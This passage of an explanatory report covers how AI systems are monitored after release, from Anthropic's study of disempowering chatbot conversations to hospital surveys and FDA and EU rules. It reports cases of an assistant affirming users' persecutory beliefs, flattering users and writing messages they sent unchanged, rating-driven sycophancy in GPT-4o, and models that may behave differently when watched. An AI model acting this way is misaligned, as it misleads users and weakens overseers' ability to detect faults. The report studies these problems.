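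In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study a harm that is hard to measure with invented cases. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see whether the user was harmed.

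The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Outsourced value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
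| Outsourced actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases of the first kind, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In cases of the last kind, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software.

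The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 of the 1.5 million) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

A few classification errors could substantially change rates this low. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. If the models wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 2,000, these errors would account for 0.05 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the total. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that measure counts a "severe" rating for a moderate case as agreement. The screening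 step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They did so less often than usual when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. A developer that monitored only satisfaction would therefore miss some of the users who most needed help. Training a model on the same ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4o.

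Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in Claude, in its users or in who chose to leave ratings. Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures, because Anthropic holds the conversations and used its own models to classify them.

### Turning conversations into tests for the next model

A developer that finds a harmful pattern can turn it into a test. Staff write new prompts that reproduce the situation without copying anyone's words, and decide what a good reply must contain. They confirm that the current model fails some of the prompts, then run every release candidate on the same prompts.

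Sharma and colleagues also used invented prompts to test a preference model, which scores replies during training. The model sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Monitoring had revealed the problem in conversations, and the test then identified a possible cause in training.

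The prompts have to target the problem, because a few hundred random ones would usually miss a fault that affects one conversation in 1,300. Only monitoring can show how often such prompts occur in real use.

Developers can't reliably test a new model by replaying a long recorded conversation. As soon as its reply differs from the old one, the user's next recorded message responds to something the new model never wrote. This is a serious limitation when testing for distorted beliefs, which grew worse as the conversation continued in most of the groups Sharma and colleagues examined. A second language model can play the user, but in Bean and colleagues' trial, results with simulated patients poorly predicted results with real people.

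### Detecting deliberate misuse

To find people who use an assistant to cause harm, developers can run a classifier, a model that flags suspicious conversations. Misuse is rare, which makes this much harder than the classifier's accuracy suggests. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, and that a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million conversations, the results would be:

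| | Misuse | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, about 1%, are correct. If the developer banned every flagged user, it would punish about 105 innocent people for each guilty one. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.99% for half of the flags to be correct.

Staff can review flagged conversations before anyone acts on them, but the volume is very large. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for a large chatbot. At that scale, the classifier would raise about a million flags daily. If each took two minutes to review, the developer would need about 4,200 reviewers working eight hours a day. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material.

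Looking at whole accounts reduces false alarms. Suppose every account has 20 conversations, and staff investigate any account with at least three flags. By chance alone, about one ordinary account in 1,000 would qualify. Someone who misused the assistant in five of the 20 conversations would almost always qualify. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a person, about 9% of investigations would be justified, compared with 1% of single flags. The gain would be smaller in practice because false flags aren't independent. For example, a nurse who often asks about overdoses might trigger the classifier every time.

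Some misuse is visible only across many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines, and that Anthropic then banned the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to find topics on which its existing classifiers flagged too many conversations or too few.

Reports from the public can reveal cases that the classifiers miss. But a person who gets harmful help from an assistant has no reason to report it, and a victim may see the resulting message or website without knowing that an assistant produced it.

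Developers report their own figures for banned accounts, and these are hard to interpret. The number can rise because misuse has grown, detection has improved or the developer has become stricter, and it leaves out everyone the developer failed to catch. Estimating undetected misuse would take a huge effort. In the example, reviewers would have to read an average of about 200,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed case.

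### Ordinary users and unintended uses

Many people use assistants for purposes the developer didn't intend, without meaning any harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), which draws on an OpenAI report, says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. But some use it to diagnose themselves when they can't easily see a doctor.

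Using a chat assistant for self-diagnosis is misuse in the broad sense. The developer can learn how people use the assistant from the topics of their conversations, then test it for those uses. Flagging the accounts of people who diagnose themselves would help nobody, and a disclaimer doesn't make the advice safer.

The way people use a chat assistant can change while the model stays the same, so a test set that once covered most conversations can become outdated. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

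### The privacy objection

People may tell a chat assistant things they wouldn't tell a doctor or a friend, and some will object to any analysis of those conversations, even if no employee reads them. Users who suspect that the company is watching may leave out details or stop asking about subjects such as suicide and abuse, where good advice matters most. Removing names from summaries doesn't resolve the objection to analysis, because the company still uses the conversation for a purpose the user may not have expected.

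Protecting privacy also limits what monitoring can reveal. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published analysis. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a user over time or ask what happened next. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, they had to study the trend using conversations that users had rated. Clicking a rating button shares the full text with the company.

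A developer could ask volunteers to share their conversations and answer questions a few weeks later, to learn about outcomes that chat records don't include. But volunteers may differ from other users, and someone whom an assistant has convinced of a conspiracy may be especially unlikely to take part.

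## What organisations monitor and what regulators require

A company that runs its own chat assistant holds the records it needs for monitoring. Most hospitals are less able to monitor their models because they buy them. In 2024, 80% of US hospitals that used predictive AI had models from the maker of their patient-record software, according to ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology. The hospital and the vendor can each monitor part of such a model's work, and each may assume that the other is doing the monitoring.

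### How many hospitals test and monitor their models

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed US hospitals' responses to the American Hospital Association's annual survey for 2023, when about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

According to ASTP/ONC's breakdown, 73% of hospitals had tested at least a few of their models for bias, including 44% that had tested most or all of them.

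| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023, most or all models | 2023, any models | 2024, most or all models | 2024, any models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored after release | not asked | not asked | 58% | 79% |

The share of hospitals that tested any models barely changed between the two years. The improvement came mainly from hospitals testing more of the models they had.

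*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that only 58.1% of hospitals in 2024 monitored their models after release. This seems to be the share that monitored most or all of their models.

Another 18% of hospitals answered "don't know" to the question about monitoring. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, probably no one has a clear duty to act on a warning.

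The survey has other limits. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, although ASTP/ONC weighted the answers to allow for this. A hospital can also count a single check as monitoring. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the accuracy question asks what proportion of models the hospital has evaluated on its own data. Some of those evaluations may have happened after release, so the gap between 71% and 58% doesn't show exactly how much more hospitals rely on testing before release.

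The survey also does not measure the quality of the tests. A hospital could have overrated Epic's first sepsis model by counting scores generated after treatment began, and still truthfully said that it had tested the model's accuracy.

Hospitals with fewer resources do less of this work. ASTP/ONC found that large hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to test locally and more likely to use predictive AI (86% of system members used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals). As more independent hospitals adopt predictive AI, more models will run in places with less capacity to check them.

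A hospital may deliberately leave some models out of its checks. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee at UW Health that validates models on local data and considers measures such as the alarm rate and the effect on patients. The committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the health system can't modify the model and others have already measured its performance well. This avoids duplicated work, but a change in the hospital's patients or cameras could still make the device less accurate.

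### The claim that 9% of AI tools have a surveillance plan

The figure reported for medical products is much lower. Dolin and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for statistically valid monitoring, wrote that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools include a plan for surveillance after release. The number appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), which examined public FDA documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The documents for 9.0% of the devices contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

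A maker could plan to track complaints and software failures without running a prospective study, and its plan might not appear in a public summary. The 9% therefore measures only how often the FDA's public documents describe such studies. It doesn't mean that 91% of makers do no monitoring, and it can't be compared with the 79% of hospitals that say they monitor at least some models.

### A comparison with banks

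In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating AI. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. ASTP/ONC compares this with financial services, where best practice is three lines of defence: the staff who run the business, risk managers and internal auditors.

The comparison makes hospitals look somewhat better than they are. A bank's three groups have different jobs, and the auditors check whether the other two have done theirs. When four hospital bodies share one job, it may not get done.

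In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance asking banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers, compare its predictions with actual results after release, and review it at least once a year. The guidance covered models in general, including those that inform lending decisions. Bank examiners could ask to see the results of these checks, whereas a hospital's AI committee generally answers to the hospital that set it up.

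Banks learn fairly reliably whether a borrower repaid, which gives them an advantage over hospitals, where clinicians may disagree about whether a patient had sepsis. But banks can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

### What stops organisations from monitoring

Rao and colleagues looked for the obstacles in 2025. They held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted their findings into six kinds of monitoring.

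| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Labels are late, expensive or unavailable |
| Operational | Whether the service runs reliably | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people use the system and how good its output is | Users ignore requests for feedback |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
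| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Rules vary between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Nobody agrees on how to measure benefits |

For all six kinds, organisations lack trusted standards for what to measure, and participants said it was often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. A hospital could therefore buy a monitoring tool and still have no rule for when to switch off a model.

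Each organisation also sees only part of the system. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, while customers often can't see the model's training data or components. Contracts and privacy law may prevent them from sharing what they know. In some workplaces, staff use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer has no logs to examine.

Participants also complained that vendors release new features quickly, and each customer has to work out how to monitor a feature before turning it on. Research can take even longer, and one participant described waiting months for permission to run a study that was exempt from the usual review of research on people.

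Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected them. Trial evidence fits this interpretation, since monitoring the model's accuracy would not have detected the red alerts that clinicians in Nairobi left unresolved.

The workshops can't establish how common each obstacle is, because how often a complaint came up depends on who attended, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. The findings are most relevant to generative AI. A hospital that runs one simple risk score may need only a daily count of alerts and a regular review of charts.

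### Who pays for monitoring

Many of the workshop participants mentioned cost, and some said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of it. The computing can be cheap, as Anthropic's Clio showed, but qualified staff cost more.

Suppose a hospital has 20 models and clinicians review ten alerts a week from each, taking ten minutes per chart. The reviews would take roughly 33 hours a week, or nearly one full-time clinician's hours. Investigating alarms, maintaining the data feeds and looking for cases the models missed would take more time.

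This cost depends more on the number of models than on the number of patients. Detecting the same fall in positive predictive value takes as many reviewed alerts at a small hospital as at a large one. If one hospital treats a tenth as many patients as another, the same monitoring costs it ten times as much per patient. This may help explain why smaller hospitals monitor less.

A vendor could spread some of the cost of monitoring over all its customers by checking the software and rerunning a fixed set of test cases once for everyone. But only the hospital has the charts that show whether local alerts were right. Vendors may also not volunteer to do their share. One workshop participant said that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless someone persuades them that they need it.

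People disagree about who should be responsible. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that continue to work well, but don't always do so. Owens thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. In a letter to the FDA, the technology trade group CTA said that few established protocols determine who should monitor generative AI in healthcare, or how.

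### The FDA's proposed exchange

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if it can rely more on monitoring afterwards.

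The paper concerns products that the FDA has not yet authorised for sale in the usual way. By September 2026, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. General chat assistants such as ChatGPT currently fall outside the FDA's oversight.

The FDA would first place each function of a device on two axes. One axis is how far the function directs or takes action. It has four positions:

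- giving information without directing action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease
- giving information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- taking action under a health professional's supervision
- taking action autonomously

Advisory AI systems mostly occupy the first two positions.

The other axis is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke patient, even if both were similarly supervised.

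The FDA is considering placing software that performs laboratory diagnosis, measurement or signal processing higher on the second axis, because users often can't check the output. This fits the evidence on overrides. Allegheny's call screeners caught many wrong scores when they had independent information, but someone reading an unexplained laboratory result may not have any.

The FDA also questions whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice to patients less directive. A conversation can start with general information and end with an instruction, so a developer would have to test the whole exchange, not just the first reply.

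Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require. Until the FDA settles that, a developer can't use the two axes to decide whether its product needs a randomised trial.

### Testing before release in two phases

The FDA compares its proposed testing with the way doctors qualify. The first phase, benchmarking, resembles a board exam and measures clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behaviour. The second, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice. A maker might test the device on past patients' inputs, run it silently on live cases, have it talk to people trained to act as patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA would expect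 more rigorous evidence for riskier devices.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the two phases are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and questions whether the new names make anything clearer. Lenz also raises the more basic problem that makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device should do, but the paper doesn't explain how to write one for a device whose output varies.

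The second phase matters more than the comparison with doctors might suggest. Bean and colleagues' trial showed that a developer relying on benchmarks alone could approve a product that members of the public can't use safely. Clinicians judging past inputs might also miss this problem, because the records may not include what a patient failed to type.

Under the FDA's proposal, makers would test the finished device, not just the language model inside it. This is sensible because the instructions, the information the system retrieves and the screen design can all change the advice a patient receives.

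### Monitoring in three parts

Crowell & Moring list three possible components of monitoring after release. The table compares them using the evidence from earlier studies.

| Component | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmarks against thresholds set in advance | A harmful change to the underlying model | New kinds of patients or questions |
| Clinicians reviewing a sample of real inputs and outputs | Unsafe replies in ordinary use | Symptoms a user left out, and what the user did next |
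| Checking for drift in patients, data or model components | A broken data feed or a change in who uses the device | Faults present since release |

The three parts complement each other, but none directly measures whether users follow good advice or reject bad advice. A maker could add follow-up calls to a sample of patients, as Penda did in Nairobi. If clinicians use the tool, the maker could also record their decisions before and after they see the advice.

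In September 2025, before it proposed the exchange, the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment and how people interact with the devices, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Change control plans

The FDA might build its monitoring requirements around predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make changes listed in its original application without applying again. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

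For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it once a year on recent patients. The maker could commit to releasing a new version only if sensitivity is at least 80% on a specified test and the positive predictive value hasn't fallen. If a version fails, hospitals keep the old one. If the maker wants to use the model for a purpose the plan doesn't cover, it has to apply to the FDA again.

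Such a plan speeds up useful updates, but the protection it provides depends on its tests. To prevent bio-creep, the plan should require each new version to be compared with earlier versions as well as the latest one. The maker should also explain in the plan how it will deal with treatment confounding.

Plans also work poorly for changes that the maker doesn't control. A company that rents a language model can't describe an update its supplier hasn't announced. Covington reports that the FDA asked how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. The agency also suggested that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. This would help with review before release, but it wouldn't oblige the supplier to keep an old version available.

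### Comments on the proposal

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies responded. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering both how independently a device operates and the consequences of its errors, but asks the FDA to refine this approach. The business group warns that badly chosen rules could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to consider whether clinicians can realistically carry out the oversight the rules assume.

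Device makers have resisted general monitoring duties. According to MedTech Dive, their trade association, AdvaMed, told the FDA that existing quality rules provide strong mechanisms for surveillance and that duplicative requirements could harm safety and innovation. AdvaMed prefers a risk-based approach because no single monitoring method suits every device.

AdvaMed is right that a heart monitor and a chatbot need different checks, but its argument doesn't show that makers already do enough. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology had disagreed with AdvaMed in an earlier debate, saying the FDA needed to update its pathways for generative AI.

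Rules probably won't come soon. The FDA says its discussion paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt these ideas. Lenz thinks the monitoring controls may require new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the overall approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

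The FDA can sometimes move sooner by deciding individual cases. It authorised the first change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority. Under its TEMPO pilot, some companies already have a version of the exchange, in which they collect data from real use while exempt from the requirement for authorisation before release. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

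### Europe's requirements at both stages

The EU's AI Act requires safeguards before and after release for systems it classes as high-risk. Before release, the maker must manage the system's risks, test it and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and reject its output or stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

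Article 72 requires the maker to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life after release. The organisation using the system must also monitor its operation and tell the maker about risks. This division makes sense because each has information the other lacks.

These duties don't apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

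Green's objection to oversight rules partly applies to Article 14. The article requires that people be able to reject bad advice, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Even if a maker provides clear warnings and an easy override, users might still follow most of the wrong advice. Tests with planted errors, before and after release, would give better evidence of whether the oversight works.

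### Would the promised monitoring take place?

Critics of the FDA's proposed exchange can object that patients face the extra uncertainty immediately, while the monitoring depends on later funding and enforcement.

Suppose the FDA lets a maker test 100 of a chatbot's replies before release instead of 300. If clinicians find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as 3%, compared with 1% after the larger test. At 10,000 replies a week, a 3% rate means 300 unsafe replies.

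If clinicians then review 50 random replies a week, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe reply within two weeks. By then, the chatbot will have given about 600 unsafe replies. If the maker never starts the reviews and nobody else notices the problem, it will have given 15,600 after a year.

In this case, the shorter test would save only about 17 hours of review, at five minutes for each of the other 200 replies, so a regulator would have little reason to let the maker skip them. Accepting monitoring in place of testing makes more sense for evidence that is slow or expensive to obtain before release, such as a large trial of patients' outcomes. Even then, monitoring could replace the trial only if the monitoring included a fair comparison group.

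Experience with other devices partly supports the objection. In *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues, and Many Studies Are Ongoing*, the US Government Accountability Office (2015) examined 313 studies that the FDA had ordered since 2007 as conditions of approving devices. By February 2015, makers had completed 20% of the studies, 72% were still under way, and 8% were inactive.

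Many of the studies were recent or needed years of follow-up, so these figures don't prove that makers ignored their obligations. But the devices could stay on sale while doctors waited for the results. Some studies also fell behind schedule because too few patients enrolled. Recruitment is harder when people can get the device without joining a study.

The FDA itself seems to have doubts about this kind of exchange. Lenz notes that the agency's guidance already allows it to approve some devices with open questions about effectiveness if later data can resolve them, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so.

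Enforcement could also be difficult. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices change. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how far anyone could trust internal monitoring, and said that organisations lack incentives to report incidents. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm that expects punishment for finding harm may decide not to look for it.

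Supporters can reply that monitoring software is easier than following patients with an implant. A chatbot's maker already has the replies, so clinicians can review a sample without recruiting participants. The maker can also withdraw a bad update within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, says its author had asked an FDA advisory committee for this exchange before the agency raised it.

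They can also point out that longer testing delays useful devices and would still leave some uncertainty about a generative system.

This argument is convincing for faults that appear in the system's replies, but less so for harm to patients. To learn whether someone delayed going to hospital, the maker has to contact that person or obtain medical records, which brings back the cost and delay of an ordinary study.

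The FDA could reduce the risk by requiring the maker to prepare the monitoring before release. The maker would name the reviewers and show that it had paid for their time and that they could detect planted faults. Authorisation could lapse automatically if the maker missed a report, so that the FDA wouldn't have to prove harm before acting. For the chatbot in the example, the first report should be due within weeks. A deadline of several years, as with many studies of implants, would let thousands of unsafe replies reach patients before the first report.
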